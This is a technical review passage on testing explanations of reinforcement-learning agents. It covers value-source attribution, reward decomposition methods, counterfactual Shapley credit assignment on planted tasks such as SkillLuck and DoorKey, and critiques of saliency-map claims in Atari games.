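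A network's internal activations may also contain the route. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to read from the activations which squares the agent would later step onto and from which direction. They then built levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, in which the agent normally took the short one. When they altered the last layer's activations to represent the long route, the agent took it 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of similar size.

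This is good evidence that the activations held a plan that affected the agent's behaviour. The experiment didn't test whether the agent's value estimate depended on the same plan. A tabular critic has no activations to probe, so the theorem applies to it in full.

A network's behaviour doesn't determine everything about it either. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to copy the same expert and used formal verification to find those that behaved identically in the environment. Some of these networks still differed in which input features influenced them most. Simulating where each policy goes would therefore not reveal this difference.

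With a complete training log, the experimenter could resolve the tie in the chain by rerunning every update in order and seeing which ending's reward reached the start. Tracing a behaviour back through the training of a large network is much harder. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) proposes a way to do this for reinforcement learning but acknowledges that its scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. Removing one record would change the agent, which would then collect different data.

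*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested such methods on a planted behaviour. A language model received extra reward early in training for answering one nonsense word with another. Several methods scored more than four times chance at finding the training samples responsible. But ranking the training steps by update size, which ignores the behaviour, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best of the other methods in two of three runs. The other methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned anything at all.

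### Recording expected visits during training

Yau and colleagues avoid working backwards by collecting the missing information as the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value they keep a belief map, H(s, a), which records how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. The map and the Q-value have matching updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

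H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere. Both updates use the same next action, a′, so if the Q-value update uses the upper route, the map records visits to that route.

The idea is closely related to the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state, which gives the Q-value when multiplied by the rewards. Belief maps should satisfy the same condition:

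Q(s, a) = sum over all s̃, ã of H(s, a)[s̃, ã] × R(s̃, ã)

In words, expected visits times rewards must equal the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this always holds for tables that start at zero. At the start, both sides are zero. Now suppose the condition holds before an update. Multiplying every term of the map's update by the rewards turns 1(s, a) into r and each H into the corresponding Q, which gives exactly the update for the Q-value. The condition therefore still holds afterwards, however far training has got. (The argument needs each entry of the map to have a fixed reward.)

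If the Q-table started at 5 and the map at zero, the two sides would not be equal at first. The mismatch would fade with enough updates, because each update replaces part of it with a discounted mismatch from the next state. The mismatch is not guaranteed to fade with deep networks, because they start with random weights and an update for one state also changes the output for others. The network that learns the map can make different errors from the one that learns the Q-values.

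Belief maps also take a lot of memory, because each state-action pair needs an entry for every other pair. A game with 3,000 pairs needs about nine million entries.

### A check that the wrong route can pass

Consider an agent one step before the fork, with only one possible move. The Q-value of that move is 2. Let the map's expected visits to the upper and lower endings be u and l. The consistency condition requires

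2u + 2l = 2

Visits of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all pass the check. If the agent always goes up, only the first is correct, and the second matches the Q-value exactly but gets the source completely wrong. The check does catch some errors, such as visits of (1, 1), which would give 4 because they count both rewards when the agent can collect only one. Hybrid Reward Architecture makes this mistake in reward decomposition.

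The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In a table, a belief map can be trusted because it followed the same updates as the Q-value, and the check only confirms that those updates were carried out correctly. With a deep network, the learned map may have diverged from the Q-values, so passing the check is much weaker evidence that the map identifies the right source.

Towers and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained agents to predict their next several rewards separately. They first trained only the sum of the predictions to match the usual target. The separate predictions did not converge to the right values, so the researchers had to give each one its own target.

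### When belief and simulation disagree

The reviewer who questioned the theorem also asked what a belief map adds to running the trained policy forward, since simulation is fairly easy. It adds very little if the critic's expectations are accurate. The two differ when the critic has learned something false about the environment.

Yau and colleagues show this in blackjack, where the player draws cards to get close to 21 without going over. They compare a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed replay buffer, a store of past experience that the learning algorithm reuses. The second agent's recorded belief does not match the forward simulation.

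For example, a player with a hard total of 16 who draws another card goes over 21 with any card from six to king. If every rank is equally likely, the chance of this is 8 in 13, or about 62%. Suppose the buffer contains only three draws from 16, and only one of them went over. A critic that fits this buffer perfectly estimates the chance as one third, and its belief map and the value estimate built from it both reflect that figure, whereas a simulation with a proper deck gives about 62%.

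Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. The simulation predicts what will happen, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use the agent. The belief map explains why the critic's estimate is too high. The simulation can't explain this because the critic never learned from those cards.

The reviewer accepted that the two could differ but objected that the example had been engineered. The summary of the reviews for Yau and colleagues also included a request for experiments showing that such mismatches occur in the real world. This criticism of the evidence is fair, since a tiny buffer makes false expectations almost certain. But it doesn't affect the distinction, and people designing a test of value attribution need to specify which of the two answers they want.

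### States where the right answer is "undetermined"

Ties also occur in ordinary tasks. Yau and colleagues found one in Taxi, a grid game about delivering a passenger. This is unsurprising, because an open grid has six equally short routes to a square two steps across and two steps down. But all the routes in Taxi lead to the same delivery reward, so only the route is undetermined. A test should therefore treat the route and the reward source as separate questions.

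If a test counts only how often a method names the ending the agent reaches, it encourages guessing. Suppose the test has 100 states, 20 of them with a tie like the one in the chain, and compares two methods that use only the values. Both are right about the 80 states without ties. One guesses on the ties, gets about half of them right and scores about 90. The other answers "undetermined" on all 20 and scores 80, although it makes no mistakes.

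A test set should therefore include tied states, with "undetermined" scored as the correct answer and a penalty for confidently naming a source. It also needs many states with a clear answer, because otherwise a method could score well by always answering "undetermined".

Whether the source of a value can be determined depends on what information the method is given. The chain makes this easy to test with three tabular agents that have identical values. At a tie, the first is built to go up, the second to go down and the third to toss a coin. A method given only the values should answer "undetermined" for all three. A method also given the policy should name the upper ending for the first agent and the lower ending for the second. For the third, it should attribute half the value to each ending, which is a definite answer and should not be scored as an expression of doubt.

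## Games with several scoring events: recovering the parts from the total reward

Value estimates alone can't show which of two equally good routes an agent will take. A record of play contains more information, including when each reward arrived and in what scene. If a driving game gives 3 points whenever the car hits a flag, a program that analyses enough of these moments might identify flags as a reward source without having that information in advance.

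Several methods receive only the total reward at each step and try to split it into parts, ideally one for each source. Researchers have tested them in games with known scoring rules, so there is a correct split to compare against, but they made most of the comparisons by eye.

Many splits add up to the total reward. For example, two parts could each get half of every reward, or one part could get all of it. Each method therefore has to define what makes a split good.

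### Parts an agent can earn separately

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for ways to split the total reward into parts. An agent pursuing one part should not collect the others along the way, and no part should be zero everywhere.

A network divides the reward in each state into shares, and a separate policy learns to collect each part. Let U(i, j) be the discounted amount of part i collected by the policy that pursues part j. The objective has two terms:

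J_nontrivial = sum of U(i, i) over all parts

J_independent = sum of U(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Training maximises J_nontrivial minus J_independent. J_nontrivial is high when every policy collects plenty of its own part of the reward, which favours splits where each part is worth pursuing. J_independent measures how much reward the policies collect from each other's parts, so subtracting it favours splits with little overlap.

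Suppose two items worth 10 each lie in opposite corners, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either one. Without discounting, the scores are:

| Split | J_nontrivial | J_independent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item in each part | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half of each item in each part | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both items in one part | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The last row has a range because the empty part gives its policy nothing to optimize, so the policy may or may not reach an item by chance.

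Grimm and Singh first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four parts, it gave each corner its own part. With three, it combined the top two corners, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. They checked these results by looking at a picture of the grid. Some runs failed, including one that put all four corners into a single part, but the failed runs had lower scores, so for each experiment they learned four splits and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing by score doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show how often a single run succeeds.

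They also tried three Atari games: Assault, Pacman and Seaquest. They ran a random policy for 100,000 steps and mapped the position of the player's character (or, in Assault, its laser) when each part gave a reward. The parts generally gave rewards in different regions of the screen, but the maps did not show which scoring event produced each reward. In Seaquest, a submarine scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers. Splitting the reward between sharks on the left and sharks on the right could satisfy the criterion, since an agent can pursue either group, but it would not match the game's rules.

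The researchers measured how completely each reward went to a single part. The scores were between 0.940 and 0.995, where 1 means no reward was divided. But a method that assigned each reward to a random part would also score 1.

### Splitting the critic's predictions

Grimm and Singh's method must start several policies from the same state, so it works only in games that can be reset to a chosen state. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) avoids this requirement by building the reward split into the critic.

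Their critic predicts a probability for each possible total of future reward, not just the average. It has a separate distribution for each part of the reward and combines them by convolution, which adds the probabilities of all combinations that give the same total. If one part is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the other is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with a probability of 25%. This assumes that the parts are independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is usually false, but a version without the assumption performed worse.

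To discourage trivial splits, the method finds the best action for each part and trains the critic to predict different distributions of total reward for those actions. If each part were half the total, both would have the same best action, so the predicted distributions would not differ.

The agents outscored Rainbow, the strong algorithm they were based on, in six Atari games. The researchers examined how the reward was split in Seaquest, mostly by eye. One part supplied most of the reward when the submarine was near the surface, where it drops off divers and refills its oxygen. The other part supplied most of it when the submarine shot sharks. In one recorded episode, the surface part favoured moving up and the shark part favoured moving down while firing. An agent that followed only the shark part soon ran out of oxygen.

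This fits both a split between divers and sharks and a split by depth, because the submarine rescues divers at the surface and shoots sharks below it. Checking the parts against every scoring event, including sharks shot near the surface, would help distinguish the two.

### The smallest set of features

In *RD2* (2020), the same six researchers, Lin, Yang and colleagues, tried a different criterion, based on which features of the state each part depends on. They look for parts that need as few features as possible, provided that no part's features are all included in another's.

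Their example is Monster-Treasure, a small grid game in which the agent gains 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for colliding with a monster. Possible splits include:

| Part A | Part B | Objects needed for A | Objects needed for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster penalty | Treasure reward | Agent, monster | Agent, treasure |
| Half of everything | Half of everything | All three | All three |
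| Everything | Nothing | All three | None |
| Monster penalty and half the treasure reward | Half the treasure reward | All three | Agent, treasure |

If we chose a split only by counting objects, we would pick the third, which needs three objects in all, over the correct one, which needs four. The condition about included features rules out every split here except the correct one. Keeping the sets small then helps exclude irrelevant features, such as the position of a decoy.

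RD2 learns a mask for each part of the reward, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. In Monster-Treasure, the researchers gave it the coordinates of the three objects and the total reward, then compared its predicted parts with the true rewards. The errors fell to nearly zero during training, and the masks approached the correct ones. In the four cases that the paper lists, no part was off by more than 0.16. In one of them, the agent finds the treasure and hits the monster on the same step. The total reward is zero, as if nothing had happened, but RD2 predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. Grimm and Singh's method could not recover these parts because it divides the total into shares, which would all be zero here.

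In the Atari game UpNDown, the agent gets 3 for hitting a flag and 2 for jumping on a car. One part predicted 2.85 and 2.78 in the two flag examples shown, and the other predicted 1.68 and 1.98 in the two car examples. The split was less clean in Gopher, where a farmer gets 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. In both gopher examples, the part that predicted the reward for holes also accounted for more than a quarter of the 0.8.

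In these games, the size of a reward identifies its source. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) uses this to split the rewards of six Atari games, including Gopher and UpNDown, with simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic could have checked RD2's parts over whole games instead of on four examples from each.

Someone also has to choose the number of parts. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether RD2 would leave the extra parts empty if there were more parts than sources. Its definition suggests that it would tend to split a real source instead, because an empty part needs no features and the empty set is included in every other set.

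### The same toy game with and without labelled rewards

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses Monster-Treasure, with two methods. Q-Mask receives the treasure and monster rewards separately, like the agents in Cliffworld, and learns which features to use for each component of the Q-value. R-Mask receives only the total reward and must infer the parts from it. Its principles are close to RD2's: the masked features should be enough to predict the reward, and each mask should keep as little as possible and overlap as little as possible with the others.

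The researchers scored the masks by their distance from the correct ones and counted anything below 1 as effective. Q-Mask averaged 0.507 and R-Mask 1.913. R-Mask's treasure mask still included the monster's coordinates. This result is less encouraging than RD2's on nearly the same task, and it suggests that success depends on details of the training. The agents' rewards did not reveal the problem, since R-Mask's agent earned an average of 2 per episode and Q-Mask's 1.97.

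R-Mask's reward predictions for one state show another kind of error. The treasure was to the agent's right and the monster to its left:

| Move | Treasure part | Monster part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 |

The sums are close to the true rewards, but the treasure part is almost 0.3 too high for every move, and the monster part is too low by a similar amount for most of them. The criteria about features can't prevent this, because a constant doesn't depend on any feature.

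An error of this size is small for a single reward but accumulates in a value estimate. With a discount factor of 0.95, an extra 0.29 on every step of an endless game adds up to 0.29 / (1 − 0.95) = 5.8. Even if the agent never reached the treasure or touched the monster, the treasure would get a component value of 5.8 and the monster about −5.8, while the total would still be right.

Lu and colleagues report R-Mask's predictions for a step in Gopher that gave the gopher and hole rewards at once. R-Mask predicted 0.827 for the gopher, against a true reward of 0.8, and 0.199 for the hole, against 0.15. They judged the masks mostly by eye and worked out which part matched which reward after training.

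### Rewards that always arrive together

Suppose a game gives a reward of 7 for carrying a lamp out of a cave and 3 for carrying out a rope, and the agent always carries out both. Every episode then has a total reward of 10, which is consistent with a split of 7 and 3, but also with 5 and 5, or 12 and −2. More episodes of this kind would not narrow the possibilities. An episode in which the agent carried out only the lamp would reveal both rewards, but a method that works from the trained agent's records may not have one to use.

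If the rules force the agent to take both items or neither, no behaviour can separate them. Grimm and Singh's objective then gives every ratio the same score. Both policies collect the full 10, so J_nontrivial and J_independent are both 10 and the score is zero. Putting the whole 10 in one part scores at least as well, so the objective can't identify the true split. RD2's criterion can't either, because the lamp or the rope alone is enough to predict the whole reward.

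Additional reward signals don't necessarily solve the problem. *LOD* (Sun and Shi, 2025) splits the rewards of many agents into a few shared objectives, which each agent weights differently. The method relies on how the agents' rewards vary over time. If lamps and ropes always arrive together, every agent's reward for them rises at the same moments, and the two look like one objective. The reward function's code would show the separate parts, and *TalkToAgent* has a language model read that code.

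The wrong ratio makes no difference until the game changes. If someone removes the rope, the reward at the exit falls to 7, but a split of 5 and 5 predicts a fall to 5. A fair test should accept "undetermined" as the correct answer when only the original records are available, even though the designer knows the numbers. It should do the same for ties between routes.

Ms. Pac-Man has a milder version of this problem. The player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this dependence may be why R-Mask's masks for the two rewards often looked alike. More varied play could help here, because a player can eat a pill and then fail to catch a ghost.

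### From the reward rule to the critic

Even a correct split recovers only the reward rule, and a critic trained on the total may rely on features outside that rule. Lu and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch in Gopher. Using agents trained with labelled rewards, they mapped which pixels influenced the predicted reward for filling a hole and which influenced the corresponding Q-value. The reward map highlighted part of the ground and the farmer, though imprecisely, while the Q-value map highlighted the scoreboard, which the critic may well have used even though it doesn't cause the reward.

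R-Mask's masks have a similar limitation, because they show which features its reward predictors use, while its Q-network receives the whole screen. When the researchers restricted the Q-network to the features in the masks, it chose the same action as it did with the full screen 84.58% of the time in Gopher and 65.75% in Ms. Pac-Man. Some actions may have changed because masked screens were unfamiliar to the network, but the masks don't capture everything that affects its choices.

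Lin and colleagues' 2019 method has an advantage here because its parts belong to the critic that chooses the actions. But it only explains agents trained this way.

Some later tests have better reference answers but divide something else. *GORDON* (2026) learns a reward for long robot tasks from demonstrations. Jumps in the learned reward closely matched the ends of subtasks as labelled by the simulator, although it was trained without those labels. This divides a task into stages, not a reward into sources. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward behind a language model's training by comparing the model's answers with those it gave before that training. The reconstructed reward, which the researchers then split into features, had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true one. They acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. A high correlation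 for the total also doesn't show that the parts are right.

Other recent work examines the value network directly. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its value network attended almost exclusively to the objects that gave rewards, such as a green button. This comparison was made by eye, and attention weights don't prove that the output depends on an object. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) calculates a causality score for each object. In a task called Defend The Line, a background object got a high score in the value network. The paper calls this incorrect, but as with any decoy, the network's estimate may really depend on the object.

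## Skill versus luck and a locked door: credit for actions checked against known causes

Credit assignment divides the reward from a finished episode among the agent's actions instead of among reward sources. Researchers can check this division if they build an environment whose rules determine which actions affect the reward.

Luck makes it hard to tell how much credit an action deserves. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays badly in a soccer game but wins because her partner Megan, whom she has never met, is a strong player. A simple learning rule would reinforce everything Alice did. Comparing the result with what she expected beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because she would have guessed that her team had an even chance. Once she accounts for Megan's skill, the win is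 roughly what she should have expected, so her own moves get almost no credit.

### A task with known causes

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a task called SkillLuck to test whether a method can tell skill from luck. The agent's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the skill branch, one choice of last action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the last action is.

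The researchers set four requirements for correct credit, which build on an earlier framework by the same group, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*:

- An action that has no effect on the outcome gets zero credit (causal admissibility).
- An action that affects the outcome gets some credit, positive or negative (causal power).
- If two actions have equal effects, the one that the baseline policy was less likely to take gets more credit (causal normality).
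- If two actions have the same baseline, the one with the larger effect gets more credit (causal effect scaling).

Each action is compared with a baseline policy, which can be an agent that moves at random, an older version of the agent, or the agent's usual behaviour.

### Replacing actions and replaying the run

Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member receives the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the group could form. Here the members are the actions in one episode.

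The calculation starts from a finished run with return Y (its total discounted reward). A simulator replays the run with some of the actions replaced by the baseline policy's choices. The agent's other actions stay the same as long as the replay is in the same state as the original run. If the replay has reached a different state, the agent's policy chooses again. Chance events also stay the same where possible, so that a difference in return reflects the actions and not new luck. The loss from replacing a set of actions Z is

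f(Z) = Y − Y_Z

where Y_Z is the return of the replay. The credit for action t is the extra loss from replacing t as well, averaged over all the sets Z that don't already contain it:

φ_t = sum over Z of [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)]

T is the number of actions and |Z| is the number in the set Z. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the actions in Z come before t.

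SkillLuck can be worked out by hand if it has only two decisions, no added noise and no discounting. Suppose the agent chose the skill branch, then the correct last action, and received a reward of 1. The baseline policy chooses at random.

| Actions replaced | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 0.75 is the average of two equally likely cases. The random first action either picks the skill branch again, where the agent's original last action still wins, or picks the luck branch, where the average reward is 0.5.

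Replacing the first action lowers the expected reward by 0.25 if the last action is kept, and by 0 if the last action has already been replaced. The first action's credit is the average of these two drops, 0.125. Replacing the last action lowers the expected reward by 0.5 if the first action is kept, and by 0.25 if the first has already been replaced, so the last action's credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.5, which is the agent's reward of 1 minus the 0.5 that a random agent receives on average.

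The advantage, a more common measure, would divide the same 0.5 differently. It is the Q-value of an action minus the average value of the state. Both branches are worth 0.5 to an agent that then acts at random, so the first action has an advantage of 0 and the last has 0.5. The Shapley calculation also uses the fact that this agent went on to choose correctly.

The advantage gives the first action no credit, which violates the causal power requirement because the other branch would have produced an average reward of only 0.5. The share of 0.125 comes from the decision to average over orders, and the rules of the task don't show that it is the right share.

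### Credit on the luck branch

If the agent chose the luck branch and won, replacing the last action changes nothing, so that action gets zero credit. Replacing the first action sends the agent to the skill branch half the time, where a random last action wins half the time. The average return falls to 0.75, so the first action gets 0.25. If the agent lost instead, the first action gets −0.25. Wins and losses are equally likely, so the credit for each action averages zero.

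Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs gives the first action more credit on the skill run than on the luck run. This is true if we compare the 0.125 from a winning skill run with the luck branch's average of zero, but that average includes losses. On a lucky win, the first action gets 0.25, twice its credit on a skilled win. If we average the skill branch over a random agent's wins and losses, the first action gets zero there too. The method separates skill from luck clearly for the last action but much less clearly for the choice of branch.

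The 0.25 also depends on keeping the random draw fixed when the last action changes. The published algorithm reuses a chance event only if both the state and the action match the original run, and otherwise draws again. If the luck reward arrives with the last action, changing that action can therefore change the reward. Each of the two actions would then get 0.1875 when the draw is a win and −0.1875 when it is a loss. The averages are still zero, but on any single run, an action with no effect gets credit. The learning experiment avoids this for the last action by giving the luck reward on step 2.

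A simpler example from the paper shows why the draw matters. A coin toss adds 100 to the return if it lands heads, and the agent's action adds 1 or 0. With the coin held fixed, changing the action from 1 to 0 always lowers the return by exactly 1. With a fresh toss, the measured drop could be 1, 101 or −99. The drop averages 1 over many runs, but a single comparison is almost useless for judging the action.

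### How earlier methods scored

Earlier methods estimate credit without replaying the run. RUDDER (2019) trains a network to predict the final return from the episode so far, and credits each step with the change in that prediction. Hindsight credit assignment (HCA, 2019) compares an action's probability before and after the outcome is known. Synthetic Returns (2021) learns which earlier states help to predict a later reward. Mesnard and colleagues' method, CCA, compares the return with the return expected given facts the agent learned later but did not cause, such as Megan's skill. Their later method, QCA (2023), compares actions at the same level of luck. COCOA (2023) measures how much an action raised the probability of a particular reward.

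Li and colleagues graded most of these on a task called Fork. It has 100 steps, and in the version they used for grading, only the first action affects the final reward. These are some of their grades:

| Method | No credit without an effect | Credit for every effect | More for less expected actions | More for larger effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | No | Partly | No | Partly |
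| RUDDER | No | Partly | No | No |
| HCA | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| CCA | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| COCOA | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| QCA, exact | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| QCA, learned | Yes | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Discounted reward, the simplest method, credits each action with the final reward, discounted by the number of steps in between. In Fork, only the first action matters, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it gets credit for 37% of the reward, while the last action gets credit for all of it.

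Synthetic Returns is not among the graded methods, but Li and colleagues criticise it, along with RUDDER, for mixing up the agent's influence with chance. They say HCA fails in SkillLuck because both branches end with the same observation, so HCA cannot tell them apart.

The two rows for QCA show that a good definition can lose its advantages when a network has to learn it. The row for counterfactual Shapley credit covers only the exact definition. Computing exact credit for a run of 100 actions would require evaluating about 10³⁰ subsets, so in practice the method samples a few and gives a noisy estimate.

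Even the exact definition does not always meet the causal power requirement. In the proof, the credit is a weighted sum with at least one nonzero term, but positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose the luck branch is replaced by one that always gives a reward of 0.75, and the agent still gets 1 on the skill branch. If the last action stays the same, replacing the first action with a random one lowers the expected reward by 0.125, because the agent sometimes gets 0.75 instead of 1. If the last action is random, replacing the first action raises the expected reward by 0.125, because 0.75 is better than the average of 0.5 from random play on the skill branch. The first action's credit is the average of these two effects, which is zero, even though the action affects the reward.

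### Learning with and without noise

To test whether the credits help an agent learn, Li and colleagues added them to PPO, a standard training algorithm. They used a version of SkillLuck with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.999, and trained each method from 50 random starting points. A run succeeded if the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time in every state where the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row. They added random noise to every reward. The paper's text covers noise with standard deviations of 0 and 3, and a figure caption also lists 10, 30 and 100.

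Without noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. The researchers attributed its slight shortfall to using only one sampled subset per run. With noise at 3, the new method outperformed all the others, and ordinary PPO failed.

The agent has to learn that the best play on the skill branch is worth about 0.45 more than the luck branch, but over 100 steps this noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 29. A replay that keeps most of the original actions also keeps most of the original noise, and the shared noise cancels when the method subtracts one return from the other.

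In Fork, with noise at 10, the new method succeeded in all of its 1,000 runs. PPO succeeded in about 5% of its runs, and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that credits actions with the return, succeeded in about 58%.

These results show that the credits are useful for training, which is indirect evidence about whether they are correct. The advantage gives the two actions different shares and can still lead an agent to the best policy with enough data. Faster learning under noise suggests that the new credits are less noisy, but it doesn't show that 0.125 and 0.375 are the right shares.

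The Combinatorial Lock tests delayed rewards instead of luck. At every step, the agent can move forward along a chain for no reward or take a shortcut that ends the episode. Reaching the end of the chain gives a reward of 1, and any shortcut is worth slightly less than half that after discounting. The researchers gave every method one example of a perfect run and tried chains of 5 to 25 steps, with 20 random starts each.

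All the older methods had collapsed by 15 steps. The new method kept working on longer chains, though less well on the longest. It needed both the credits and replay of the parts of past runs where the credits were largest, and neither was enough alone. It also used 16 simulated replays for every real episode, so although it needed fewer episodes than its competitors, it didn't use less simulation in total.

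### The key, the door and the choice of baseline

DoorKey is a grid game in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, where it receives the only reward. Li and colleagues used the 5 × 5 version and calculated the credit for each action in a perfect run of 13 steps. They sampled 4,096 subsets each time they did the calculation. In this run, the agent picks up the key on step 3 and opens the door on step 8.

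With a random baseline, picking up the key got about as much credit as opening the door. This is the right result for a key that is valuable only because it opens the door. A method that credited only actions with an immediate reward would miss both actions.

But nearly every other step got a similar amount, including ordinary moves and turns. All 13 steps have to be right for the run to succeed on time, and a random agent seldom gets them right. In the extreme case where replacing any step loses the whole reward, the Shapley formula gives each step one thirteenth. Equal credit for the key and the door therefore reflects that both are necessary, but doesn't show that the method has identified them as the important events. The credits taper off after the door because a random agent is more likely to reach the goal by chance when it is already close.

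The researchers then kept the agent's run the same but changed the baseline to a policy that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. This policy already makes the right moves once the door is open, so those moves got almost no credit. The credit went in equal shares to the key, the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would not have made.

The winning skill run shows the same effect with exact numbers:

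| Baseline policy | First action | Last action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random both times | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Always the skill branch, then random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always the luck branch, random last action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always the skill branch and the right last action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the baseline plays exactly as the agent did, so replacing an action changes nothing. Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline during training, so once the agent has learned the task perfectly, its actions get no credit on average. This suits training, since there is nothing left to improve, but someone who wants to know why the agent succeeded would need a different baseline.

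### Is there a true credit to recover?

One objection is that Li and colleagues chose the requirements, built a method to meet them, and then graded competing methods by them. Exact QCA falls short in the table above only because it ignores how likely the baseline was to take an action. A researcher who didn't want credit to depend on a baseline would not count this as a failure. If the correct credit changes with the baseline, one can also ask in what sense the researchers know the true answer.

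The objection is weaker for some requirements than for others. The last action on the luck branch has no effect under any baseline, so a method that gives it credit on average is wrong, whatever we think of Shapley values. SkillLuck therefore provides a planted answer here, much like a decoy. The objection is stronger for the exact shares on the skill branch, which follow from the rules only after someone has chosen a baseline, a way of handling chance and a way of averaging.

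Measuring how much an action contributed requires choosing a baseline to compare it with, and that choice can be stated. Chenchen Zhang (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models. Zhang rejects an assumption-free "ground-truth credit" label as the target for benchmarks and asks instead for reproducible comparisons that specify the alternative actions, the policy that continues the episode and the treatment of chance. Zhang also asks for a measure of uncertainty, which half of the 42 papers in the survey's detailed audit did not report.

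Records of past behaviour may not be enough for such a comparison. The survey gives a proof that can be illustrated with a light that the agent sees but the log doesn't record. The agent presses the left button when the light is green and the right button when it is red, and it always gets a reward. The left button might always work while the right one works only under a red light, or the right button might always work while the left one works only under a green light. The log is the same in both cases, but the better button is different, so no method can tell from the log alone which one deserves more credit.

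Li and colleagues avoid this problem with a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Many real environments don't allow this, but some teams of language models do. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) sets out when the written record of such a team contains its complete state, so that researchers can rerun the team from an earlier point with a different action and check the credit against the result.

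Reruns can still give unreliable estimates. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that has no built-in correct credit for actions. At 172 points in past episodes, a language model continued the task after its original action and after each of four alternatives. The original action's credit was its success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives. Zhang did this twice with different random seeds, using 16 continuations per action each time.

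The two sets of credits agreed fairly well on size, with a correlation of 0.736, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.330. Within single episodes, they ordered 103 of the 150 untied pairs the same way. Only 3 of the 172 credits in the second set were clearly different from zero. If a new method disagreed with one of these rankings, it would be hard to tell whether the method or the ranking was wrong. Planted tasks such as SkillLuck avoid this problem for actions that have no effect, because the rules fix their correct credit at zero.

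## Atari and Crafter: editing the game to test what a network responds to

Researchers can test what a trained network responds to by making counterfactual edits to the game state, such as replacing a treasure with bare ground. These edits work on networks that learned only from the total reward, so they can test post-hoc explanations. Replaying the game with different actions instead tests how much each action contributed to the reward.

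### Stories told from saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the parts that most influence a network's output. Researchers have long used these maps to explain how agents play Atari games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. These claims came from 11 of the papers. In 40 of the claims, the writers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 came with further evidence.

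Some of the explanations were unfalsifiable. One was that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone would refute a claim that an agent had misunderstood something.

They proposed stating each claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. A claim in this form predicts what should happen when the objects move. They tested such predictions with Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters change the game's internal state and then draws the picture as usual.

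Three types of map were made for each edited state. A Jacobian map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output. A perturbation map shows the effect of blurring one small region at a time. An object map shows the effect of covering whole detected objects, such as enemies, with the background colour.

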